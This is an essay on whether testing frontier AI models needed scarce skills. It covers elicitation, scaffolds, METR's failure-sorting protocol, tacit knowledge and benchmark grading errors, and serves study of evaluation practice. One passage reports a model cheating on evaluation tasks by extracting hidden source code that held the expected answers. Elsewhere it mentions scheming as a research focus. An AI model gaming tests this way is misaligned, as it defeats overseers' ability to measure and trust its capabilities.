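# Were the skills for testing frontier AI models scarce enough that governments had to recruit from the AI safety community?

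## What is being claimed, and what would make a skill scarce?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "general-purpose" to mean that the same model can do a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. New models keep overtaking older ones, so any list of frontier models dates quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on broad tests is no more than a year behind the best.

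In 2023 governments began to test frontier AI models themselves, mainly for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping with cyberattacks. They mainly use capability evaluations, which test what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it. To staff this work, governments hired and contracted many people from AI companies and from alignment nonprofits, which work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Whether governments had to recruit from these groups depends on how scarce testing skills were.

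Three organisations did much of the testing that bears on this.

METR is a nonprofit that measures what the most advanced AI agents can do. It began inside the Alignment Research Center as ARC Evals, according to the EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*, and took its present name in late 2023. It has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and accepts free use of AI companies' models but no money from them.

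Apollo Research dates its work from 2023 and focuses on what *About Apollo* calls scheming, meaning an AI system covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and was then called the AI Safety Institute before taking its current name. It now belongs to the Cabinet Office under that department's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

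### Why a score depends on the tester

A language model only produces text, so to test whether it can break into a practice server, for example, the tester connects it to a computer through software called a scaffold. The scaffold runs the model's commands, returns the results and prompts it for the next step until the model finishes or uses up its budget. A grader then checks whether it succeeded. The tester chooses nearly everything in this process, including the wording of the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computing. These choices can affect the result. If the scaffold cuts off long outputs and the model never receives an error message it needs, the model may fail a task it could have completed with a few lines of code changed in the scaffold, and the test will understate its ability.

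Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show its full ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performs on a test and what it could do with better elicitation.

By 2026 researchers generally accepted that a model's test score could differ from what the model was capable of. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which ran five models through three scaffolds on one fixed set of tasks, states that published scores mix what the model can do with what the scaffold lets it do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used a single simple scaffold and, partly for that reason, presented its results as a conservative lower bound. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR found that, on some tasks, changing the elicitation moved scores much more than changing the model version.

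More effort does not always make the score more accurate, however. The guidelines in METR's *Resources*, an early collection of tools for testing autonomous abilities, tell evaluators to look for failures that a developer could easily fix and to correct for them. Evaluators will underestimate the model if they miss such a failure, and overestimate it if they mistake a real limitation for one. The dispute is about how many people could judge well which failures were easy to fix.

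### Two claims, and three groups of people

In its strongest form, the scarcity claim is that an able engineer from a bank or a physics department would have delivered test scores on time in 2023, but the scores would have been too low. A weak tester fails to draw out all that a model can do, and the resulting low score on a dangerous ability looks reassuring. On this view, good elicitation, as this skill is called, took know-how that people had picked up from months of daily work with the newest models, and little of it was in print. The people who had it worked at a handful of AI companies and nonprofits, while governments wanted answers within months.

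The opposing claim is that elicitation is ordinary engineering plus persistence. A scaffold is software, and improving one means reading logs, changing something and running the test again, which is routine work for machine learning engineers in every industry. The field was so young in 2023 that its first practitioners had largely taught themselves, and a competent newcomer with the same models to practise on could have caught up within months. On this view, governments hired from the safety community because its members had entered the field first and wanted the jobs.

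Hardly anyone has explicitly defended either claim. Most writing on evaluation has some other purpose and only implicitly supports one side.

The scarcity claim also groups together people with different experience. General engineers at AI companies train models and build products on them. Many work on post-training, in which the developer teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools after its initial training on text. This is close to elicitation, because both involve getting useful behaviour out of a model that already has the underlying ability. Safety staff at the same companies study how models could cause harm and how to prevent it. People at alignment nonprofits worked on similar problems with whatever access the companies gave them. "Safety community" here means the companies' safety staff, the nonprofits and like-minded academic groups, but not the general engineers.

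If general engineers at the labs could elicit a model's capabilities as well as their safety colleagues could, governments needed to recruit from the labs but could have done without the safety community. Published biographies seldom show which group a recruit came from. AISI describes its technical staff as coming from industry, academic and nonprofit labs, and says its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. That doesn't show whether a person learned elicitation in a safety team, in a product team or after joining the government.

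### When is a recruit required?

Recruits from the safety community were required only if three things were true together:

- (a) the skill changed results;
- (b) few people outside the community had it;
- (c) others could not learn it before governments needed it.

If any one of these fails, the recruits may still have been useful, or faster, or cheaper to train. They were not necessary.

Condition (a) requires more than a higher score. If a skilled tester gets a model through nine steps of a simulated attack and a novice gets it through seven, the difference matters when the level that would worry a minister lies between the two. Condition (b) requires comparing the safety community with both the world at large and the labs' general engineers, because a skill could be rare in the world but common among those engineers.

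Condition (c) is about time, and METR's guidelines are ambiguous on it. METR hoped that a small team could carry out its recommended level of elicitation within a month, "once they're set up and experienced" at such work. A month is short, but it doesn't include the time the team needs to gain that experience, and the two claims differ on how long that takes.

All three conditions compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In an invented example, a government team hires an engineer from an alignment nonprofit to test models for hacking ability, and the recruit gets a new model to solve 12 of 20 tasks in the first month. The runner-up, an engineer from a search company, would have got it to solve 7 in the first month and 12 by the third. The recruit's background therefore adds five tasks if the government must report after one month, but none if it must report after four.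 The comparison must also include what the recruit would have done at the nonprofit, where they might have tested the same model and passed the results to the same officials under contract.

There is only indirect evidence of how well the people governments would otherwise have hired would have done the job. No study found so far measures this directly, and no government is known to have filled half its posts from the safety community and half from elsewhere and then compared the scores. The available evidence covers how much elicitation changes scores, how outsiders have fared at similar work, how long training takes, and what the people doing the hiring said they were short of.

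### Tacit knowledge

The scarcity claim relies on the idea that some know-how cannot be passed on in writing. This is usually called tacit knowledge, a term from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) argues that people know things they cannot put into words. A cyclist, for example, stays upright without being able to explain how. Polanyi thought that intellectual skills work the same way. A medical textbook lists the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside, under a teacher's guidance. Telling whether a model lacks an ability or is failing for a fixable reason looks like a similar diagnostic skill, though the resemblance is not proof by itself.

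The sociologist Harry Collins made the idea testable in *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which followed the spread of a new gas laser from the Canadian defence laboratory that had announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Journal articles, preprints and internal reports were available, but nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up.

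Part of the trouble was that the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, as Collins later explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), and nobody had thought this worth writing down. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench, so the wire was too long and the laser did not work.

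The same study gives a reason to be careful with experts' accounts of their own craft. One source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found the job impossible, but an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success. Experienced people can insist on details that don't matter, as well as fail to mention ones that do. Evaluators may be right that their own work is hard to learn, but their saying so is weak evidence.

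It is easy to tell whether a laser works but harder to tell whether a model test does, so a later case is a closer comparison. A team in Moscow had reported for about twenty years that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, lose energy extraordinarily slowly, and Western laboratories could not reproduce the figures. Collins (2000) explains in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* that errors in this measurement nearly always make the crystals seem to lose energy faster, because energy leaks away through the clamp, the thread and the remaining air. A group in Glasgow would repeat the measurement over a morning, get the same number several times and be tempted to accept it. They learned from a visiting Russian physicist to distrust that number and keep varying the set-up for days. They matched the Moscow range in June 1999, about a year after first visiting Moscow.

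Elicitation is lopsided in much the same way. A tester who gets the same low score five times sees no sign that the model could score higher, and may lack only the habit of doubting low scores.

Collins defines tacit knowledge as abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. This definition suggests a way to test whether elicitation is a tacit skill. One group of able engineers would get the published guides, the scaffold code and the model. A similar group would get the same materials and spend a few weeks working beside an experienced evaluator. If only the first group got stuck, the skill would be tacit. If both groups reached the same scores, it would be ordinary technical knowledge, even if few people had it yet.

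Even clear evidence that the skills were tacit would only partly support the claim that they were scarce. Riding a bicycle is a tacit skill, and nearly everyone can do it. The Glasgow physicists needed a few weeks of contact, spread over a year, and one of them then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. A government in the same position would have needed someone who had done the work before, but not a whole staff of such people, provided there was time to teach the others.

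Tacit skills also become routine. People mention details they had previously left out, and researchers work out why a trick works and write it down. Eventually somebody packages the procedure so that users need little skill. AISI attempted roughly this with Inspect, its free evaluation software, as did METR with its task standard and workbench. Elicitation could therefore have been tacit in 2023 and teachable from a manual three years later.

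Collins says a visit can also pass on tricks that people keep to themselves. He finds such secrets philosophically dull, but they bear directly on AI companies. Brundage and colleagues observe that much of how these companies build, evaluate and safeguard their models remains opaque to outsiders. An outsider may lack a lab's methods because the lab keeps them secret, even if they would be easy to teach. In that case, a government could hire anyone who had worked on those methods, whether or not they were safety-minded.

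### Other things that can run short

A government can struggle to fill testing posts even when plenty of people have the skill. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation and finance, and distinguishes an auditor's capacity (staff and money) from its competence (expertise) and its access to information. It argues that public bodies can build all three, and advises AI safety institutes to build expertise by doing the audits. The study did not measure how well the regimes worked, and its cases do not show how fast competence grows. It therefore helps answer whether governments could learn the work, but provides almost no evidence on whether they could have learned it in time.

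Capacity depends on people's willingness as well as their skill, and outsiders easily mistake a lack of willingness for a lack of skill. Thousands of engineers might be able to do a job that only forty apply for. If most of the forty come from the safety community, because they care enough about the subject to accept the terms, the resulting team looks the same as if nobody else had been able to do the job. The remedies differ, because better pay or wider advertising attracts able people who weren't interested before but doesn't give anyone a skill they lack.

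Trust can also be scarce. A company that lends out an unreleased model wants to know who will handle it, and an official who can't check a result has to decide whether to believe the person who brings it. Personal contact builds trust as well as passing on skill, so the two are hard to tell apart afterwards. The Glasgow group believed the Moscow measurements after a few days in Russia, long before anyone had shown them such a measurement. Trust alone might have made a recruit whom the labs already knew valuable to a government in 2023.

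Even skilled testers need access to the models. Brundage and colleagues argue that outside assessors often lack enough access to judge risk. In September 2026 Apollo Research went further, arguing that meaningful external testing requires evaluators embedded in the company, with the same access as employees. Access also affects how many people become skilled, because people learn elicitation by practising on capable models. If only a few hundred people had been able to work closely with the best models before 2023, only a few hundred could have become good at testing them, and limited access would have caused what looked like a shortage of talent.

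## What does a frontier model evaluator have to be able to do?

An agent evaluation shows most of what the job involves. In this kind of test, the model has to carry out a task on a computer, not just answer questions. The evaluator chooses or builds tasks, finds out how long they take people, connects the model to a computer and runs it. The evaluator then reads what the model did, fixes whatever broke, runs a second set of tasks that nobody has tuned the system on, and writes a report.

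Some of this work is ordinary software engineering or experimental method. Some of it needs subject expertise, for example in hacking, which people outside the safety community also had. Only familiarity with how language models behave could plausibly have been confined to a few labs and nonprofits in 2023.

### Tasks and human baselines

Evaluators choose tasks by starting from a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and which abilities each step needs. Suitable tasks sometimes exist already. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, recommends surveying public tests first. Evaluators should read individual questions where they can, and check whether the leading models all score too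 high for the test to distinguish them.

Otherwise the evaluator has to build tasks. METR's *Specification* lists what the plan for a new task might contain: how to set up the computer environment, the instructions to the model, the steps and where the hard ones come, an estimate of the time and cost for a human, and a scoring scheme. METR invited the public to do this work. Its *Bounty* asked for tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally some that would take more than twenty, and it wanted failure to reflect a lack of ability, not a bug. METR's template for task writers includes a trial run by another person. Writing a good hacking task requires knowing hacking and how to program, and METR evidently thought people with those skills existed outside its own circle.

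Faulty tasks still get through. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined a well-known test in which models act as airline customer service agents. They looked for tasks that nearly every model failed, or that more capable models failed more often than weaker ones, and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine of these, the "correct" answer contradicted the airline policy that the model had to follow. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. They did not repair the tasks, so nobody knows how the models would have done on corrected versions. They later learned that another group had already found many of the same errors, which suggests that finding them takes patience more than rare insight.

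Evaluators measure how hard a task is by timing people on it. METR (2024) sorts tasks into seven levels, with level L covering tasks that take a person between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes. Level 0 covers questions that take one to four minutes. Level 3 covers jobs of one to four hours, such as making a phishing site with a plausible login page. Level 6, at 64 to 256 hours, includes finding a weakness in a network and writing a worm to exploit it. The evaluator averages the model's success rate within each level, adds the averages to get a total L, and converts it into hours using H = 4^L / 60. If a model solves 100 per cent of tasks at level 0, 94 per cent at level 1, 80 per cent at level 2, 50 per cent at level 3, 10 per cent at level 4 and none above that, its total is 3.34, which converts to about 1.7 hours.

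METR's later and better-known measure, the time horizon, is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Both measures depend on hiring suitable people and timing them fairly, which is familiar but expensive experimental work. The tasks behind the original time horizon mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and testing better models requires longer tasks.

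### The scaffold loop

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes the loop in which the model and scaffold exchange messages. The model first receives a description of its role and then the task. It replies with some commentary and usually a tool call, which is a request to run a command or code. The scaffold runs it in a sealed-off Linux computer and sends back the result. If a reply contains no tool call, the scaffold inserts a standard message asking the model to continue. In AISI's hacking tasks, the loop ended when the model submitted the right answer, ran out of room for text, or had used 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

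Each part of the loop can break:

- **Truncated instructions.** The scaffold formats the first message wrongly and cuts off the end of the task. The model then works on a problem that nobody set.
- **Lost context.** A model can take in only so much text at once. On a long task the scaffold has to drop or summarise earlier messages, and it may drop the password that the model found an hour ago.
- **Wrong tool formats.** The scaffold gives the model the wrong syntax for a tool, or the model writes its request in a form that the scaffold can't read.

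Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models through nine tests for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a Princeton-led project. Several of their scaffolds stopped working when OpenAI removed a setting from two of its models. In one test, the task required the model to leave the answer blank if it could not find the information, while the scaffold required it to give an answer and mark it as false. Some models explained in the answer box why they were not answering, and lost marks. On three of the tests, models met at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, though the obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure.

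An able software engineer can trace nearly all of these faults. The hard part is noticing them, because a scaffold can fail silently and still produce a score. It has also become easier to use engineering that others have built. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) records the free release of Hawk, its platform for running large-scale evaluations, for users including at least one government unit.

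### Running the model and reading the transcripts

The network of government evaluators advises starting with small runs, to catch bugs before spending much on computing. The full run needs repeated attempts at each task, because the same model with the same instructions may succeed once and fail the next time. If the evaluator wants to be 95 per cent confident that a model is below a danger threshold, but the margin of error still includes the threshold, METR's 2024 protocol requires them to run all the tasks again or treat the model as above it. The evaluator also sets a spending limit, which METR suggested should be at least twice what a human would cost for the same task. The AI Security Institute has since found that modest limits can make a model seem less capable than it is. Anyone trained in experimental science would recognise most of these decisions.

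Reading transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, is less familiar work. AISI's study covered nine models, 71 hacking tasks and ten attempts at each, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long. About 30 per cent of one model's transcripts ran to around 800 messages, and nearly all the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually submitted this as its answer, so the scaffold marked it wrong and asked the model to continue, and the refusals were scored as ordinary failures. AISI called this a serious fault in its results, since it could not tell whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried. Other models gave up less obviously, by declaring the task impossible or by asking the user for help and no longer using their tools.

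Searching transcripts for apologetic words can miss many of a model's refusals. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a model did unexpectedly badly on hacking tasks. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" turned up a few refusals, but reading by hand showed that models also refused in many other words. The paper recommends first reading transcripts where the model hit a limit, succeeded in suspiciously few steps, or solved a hard task but failed an easier one. A newcomer can follow that list in an afternoon, but no such list existed in 2023. Even in 2026, Dubois and colleagues, who work at AISI, METR and several other evaluators, wrote that much of the knowledge was in blog posts and internal reports.

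### METR's rules for handling failures

Once the evaluator knows why the model failed, they have to decide which failures count. In March 2024 METR published what appears to be the first detailed written protocol for this.

The evaluator starts with basic elicitation. If the model does not already follow instructions and use tools reliably, the evaluator trains it further to do so. They then give it the best scaffold available, with at least a command line, room to reason step by step and some way of managing long tasks. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that performs best. METR supplied some simple scaffolds but expected AI companies to have "significantly better agents" of their own. A company's general engineers would have known its scaffolds at least as well as its safety staff did.

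The evaluator next runs the model on a set of practice tasks and sorts its failures into three types.

*Spurious failures* have little to do with the model's underlying ability. A bug fix, a small change to the scaffold or a little extra training removes them, and the same fix works on almost any task. METR's examples include truncated instructions, ethical refusals, and a model that submits its answer unchecked with much of its budget unused. A model may also respond that it cannot use the internet when it can, or do half the job and suggest that someone else finish it. The evaluator must address all of these failures, even those that first appear in the final test. The evaluator may either repair the fault and run the task again, patch over it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

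*Real failures* have no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more effort would help. For example, the model may misunderstand a difficult technical idea, forget its goal, or struggle to use information from earlier in the task. The evaluator makes an honest attempt to fix these failures on the practice tasks, but does not correct any that still occur in the final test.

*Tradeoffs* are failures that are easy to fix for the task at hand, but the fix might do harm on other tasks. A model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. Telling it to hurry would help on this task but cause mistakes on others. METR lets evaluators either treat tradeoffs like spurious failures and fix them in the final test, or work on them during practice, covering at least the five most important types of failure, and leave the rest unfixed.

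Practice ends when no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five if new types keep appearing. The final run then uses held-out tasks, which the evaluator has not used for tuning. Otherwise the score might only show how well the scaffold suits the tasks it was tuned on. The network of government evaluators calls tuning and reporting on the same data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Machine learning engineers in any industry learn to separate their data like this.

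Repairing failures during the final test is much less common, and it gives the evaluator room to cheat. METR therefore wanted a third party to be able to check each remaining failure against the transcript. It treats a drop in the score after an evaluator excludes or repeats runs as a sign of gaming. METR also warns that scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task suggest ambiguous instructions or recurring crashes, and that failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Evaluators should also try the whole procedure on a model whose abilities they already know.

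The report explains why the model failed each task, and the evaluators say they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

METR acknowledged that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by its own method, or confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure were distinct. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", based on its experience of which failures had seemed easy to fix. So in early 2024 one of the most experienced groups in the field had no tested method to teach newcomers. The veterans' advantage over newcomers was that they had watched many models fail.

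### One set of runs, several scores

An invented example shows how much the sorting matters. A model attempts 20 held-out tasks and solves 6. The evaluator reads the other 14 transcripts and finds 5 spurious failures: the scaffold cut off the instructions twice, the model refused twice on ethical grounds, and a tool crashed once. Another 3 are tradeoffs, in which the model used up its budget checking its own work. The remaining 6 are real failures, in which the model misunderstood the technique the task required.

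| What the evaluator does | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every failure as a failure | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Fixes the instructions and the crash but lets the refusals stand | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Fixes all five spurious failures | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Fixes those five, and mistakes two real failures for spurious ones | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Fixes the spurious failures and the tradeoffs | 14 of 20 | 70% |

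The model is the same in every row. Scores of 55 and 70 per cent are both correct under METR's rules, because METR lets the evaluator decide how to treat tradeoffs. That decision depends on the threat model, since an attacker who cares about one task can tune the model for that task and ignore any damage to its performance on others.

The 55 per cent score is also correct only if all five repaired runs succeed. If the evaluator reruns those tasks and the model genuinely fails two, the score is 45 per cent. An evaluator who takes METR's quickest option, counting spurious failures as successes, would miss those two failures.

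In a real case the spread was far wider. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual practice, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Better engineering might have closed some of the loopholes beforehand, but once the runs were in, the evaluators had to decide what the test was supposed to measure.

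### Which decisions need experience?

One remark in METR's guidelines supports the view that outsiders could do the work. Some spurious failures come from a model's habits, such as refusing or giving up early. According to METR, attentive people who can follow complex instructions should be able to spot and correct these without any special knowledge of the task. METR also expected that GPT-4, with training, could identify them accurately, and that the same mistake would recur in the same direction. If METR is right, a careful graduate with a checklist would have caught the two refusals in the invented example.

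The remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR offered it as a way to recognise this kind of failure, not as something it had observed when outsiders tried. It also covers only habits, so it does not help anyone decide whether a model that misuses a technique has reached its limit or needs a better prompt.

METR's overall standard for adequate elicitation is even harder to apply. The evaluator has to judge whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's score. That requires knowing roughly what other good teams can achieve, and in March 2024 much of that knowledge was inside the AI companies. An engineer from a bank could have followed every step of the protocol correctly without having grounds to sign the final declaration.

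In mid-2025 UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* described elicitation as "part science, part craft". Over two months, AISI staff had drawn up a checklist that covers choosing a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing glaring failures and trying the known prompting techniques. They left the more intuitive and creative parts as evolving norms, maintained by a working group. But AISI also said that current methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. If that is right, experience with older models loses some of its value as new ones appear, and newcomers have less to catch up on.

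Written guidance still has gaps where the judgement is hardest. The 2026 guidance from the government network covers automated tests in general but excludes agent evaluations, for which it refers readers to other documents, including METR's 2024 protocol. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

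Software now does some of the transcript reading. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and find the passages worth checking. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, describes a similar system for transcripts too large for experts to review consistently. In that system, experts still decide at the outset what the evaluation should establish and what counts as success.

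## How much did skilled elicitation change the results?

In the published experiments relevant to condition (a), whether skill changed results, one team keeps the tasks fixed, varies the scaffold, the post-training or the computing budget, and measures how much the score changes. The details give some idea of how much of that change depended on the tester.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) proposed a common scale for gains from anything that improves a model after its initial development, from fine-tuning to scaffolds. The scale estimates how much more computing the developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a scaffold makes a model perform as well as one trained with five times the computing, it counts as a fivefold gain. The scale is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't distinguish the developer's fine-tuning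 from an outside tester's scaffold, and the scarcity claim is mostly about the tester.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR published an experiment that separated the two. METR wanted to know how much safety margin to add to a test result, since a developer might improve a model after the test, or a thief might improve a stolen copy.

METR first tested the raw version of GPT-4, before any post-training, in a "basic" scaffold with a short prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for running Python code. It then tested GPT-4 as OpenAI first released it, and then OpenAI's June 2023 update. The scaffold stayed the same, except that the raw model also got a worked example in its prompt.

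From there it kept the June model and improved the scaffold in three steps, which roughly retraced its own engineering over the previous year:

- It switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls.
- It added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and reading images, adjusted the prompts and made the scaffold more robust.
- It had the model propose eight actions at every step and let a reward model pick one. The reward model was a copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

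The 195 tasks came from 12 families, and METR had used none of them while developing its agents. They included repairing faulty servers, copying a simple web game and optimising an unknown function. Three sets of questions made up 55 per cent of the weight, and two hacking tasks made up 2 per cent. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

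| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | Basic | 5% (±2) |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% (±6) |
| June 2023 release | All tools and reward model | 38% (±6) |

METR calculated that OpenAI's post-training raised the score by about 26 points. METR's own work raised it by another 8 points, but that gain was not statistically significant, so it could have come from the choice of tasks.

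METR's numbers do not support the interpretation in *Frontier Lag* that elicitation matters much more than model version. The 26-point gain came from the developer's training and was comparable to the gain from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 with METR's best scaffold. The tester added less than a third as much. A reader who takes "elicitation" to mean what an evaluator does would overestimate how much evaluators added.

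Anyone who tested the released GPT-4 got OpenAI's post-training with the model, so a government didn't have to reproduce that work. That left testers to add the 8 points, on which METR had spent what it called nontrivial effort.

One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad*, also concluded that METR's labour had achieved little for the effort compared with waiting six months for the labs to do better post-training. An official who has to report on this month's model can't wait six months, but the comparison gives a sense of how large the effect was.

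The same experiment also provides the best early evidence that a tester could make a model perform worse. METR ran two well-known open-source agents. One was AutoGPT, in a release from August 2023. The other used LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, to implement ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model, even though METR had given the LangChain agent the basic scaffold's code for cutting long outputs and stopping commands that ran too long. Without that code, the LangChain agent performed very poorly.

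An engineer who made the obvious choice in 2023 and downloaded a popular agent could therefore have ended up with a lower score than one who wrote a simple loop and checked that it worked. AutoGPT's developers were careful, but they had built their software for other purposes.

These two results support different sides of the dispute. Once OpenAI had trained the model well, a year of specialist work on scaffolds added little. Having a sound basic scaffold mattered more, and popular software did not always provide one. Getting one took some competence, but the basic scaffold was short and simple, and METR published the code.

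The exact figures are uncertain. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5 per cent is probably too low and OpenAI's share of the gain too high. It had also favoured tasks on which its agents had some success but weren't perfect, which exaggerates differences between them. On the other hand, it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it left several obvious techniques untried. The most important caveat for governments, which test for dangerous abilities, is that the tasks weren't chosen to represent them. OpenAI may have trained its models less thoroughly for those abilities, which would leave a skilled tester more to find.

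### Commercial scaffolds against plain ones

By 2026 the AI companies sold their own polished scaffolds, developed by teams of engineers, most notably Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It was therefore reasonable to suspect that METR's plainer scaffolds were making models look weaker than they were.

In February 2026 a researcher at METR compared scaffolds by running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's more elaborate scaffold. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action. Claude Code and Codex have much longer prompts, which include instructions to keep to-do lists, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each tuned their scaffold to their own models. METR had not tuned ReAct or Triframe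 to any one family of models.

The researcher found that the models' time horizons were longer with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7 per cent of bootstrap samples, and longer with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5 per cent.

Bootstrap samples show how much a result depends on which tasks were in the test. A computer draws tasks at random from the original set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the set. From five tasks labelled A to E, one sample might be A, A, C, D, E. The computer works out both scaffolds' time horizons on that sample, notes which is longer, and repeats the process many times. If one scaffold wins in nearly every sample, about 97.5 per cent by the usual standard, a few tasks that happened to favour it can't explain its lead.

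Claude Code won in 50.7 per cent of samples, which is about even. Codex won in only 14.5 per cent, against about 85 per cent for METR's Triframe scaffold, but that difference is not statistically significant. Earlier trials at METR with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also shown no major improvement from the commercial scaffolds.

A bootstrap resamples the same runs, so it can't detect errors in them. To find such errors, the METR researcher read transcripts from tasks where a commercial scaffold had done far worse than METR's own. In some cases, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored them. Opus 4.5 also seemed as if it might still be improving when it ran out of its 8 million tokens in Claude Code, but a further run with 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

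Some of what remained was a mismatch between the products and the tests. Codex and Claude Code are mostly for people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by reporting to a user who wasn't there and offering to do more if asked. The researcher thought that small changes, such as prompting the models not to give up early, might make the commercial scaffolds moderately better.

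For these models, then, a tester with a simple loop lost little or nothing by not having the labs' scaffold engineering. The comparison does not show what a novice would have scored, because an experienced team set up both sides. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study, and less on the rest. That is a modest amount of work for a government team, though less experienced people might have needed longer.

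### When the scaffold did matter

A much larger discrepancy had come to light a few months earlier in CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce a scientific paper's results using the paper's code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, its standard scaffold for the test, and reported a score of 42 per cent. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code. After three days of checking, the team confirmed this in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, with a score of 78 per cent.

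Carlini had also found grading errors. The graders had run each task three times by hand to set a margin for rounding differences. When all three runs gave the same number, the margin was zero, so the scoring code rejected answers that were only slightly different. Other questions were vague enough to have more than one valid answer. After the team regraded eight tasks and removed one that was no longer reproducible, Opus 4.5 scored 95 per cent.

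The people who got 42 per cent had designed the benchmark and were among the most careful evaluators in the field. Their scaffold worked better than Claude Code for the older Opus 4.1, which scored 51 per cent in it, almost 10 points more. But Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44 to 62 per cent when it moved to Claude Code. The team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with its own scaffold, or that detailed instructions that had helped weaker models may have hindered stronger ones.

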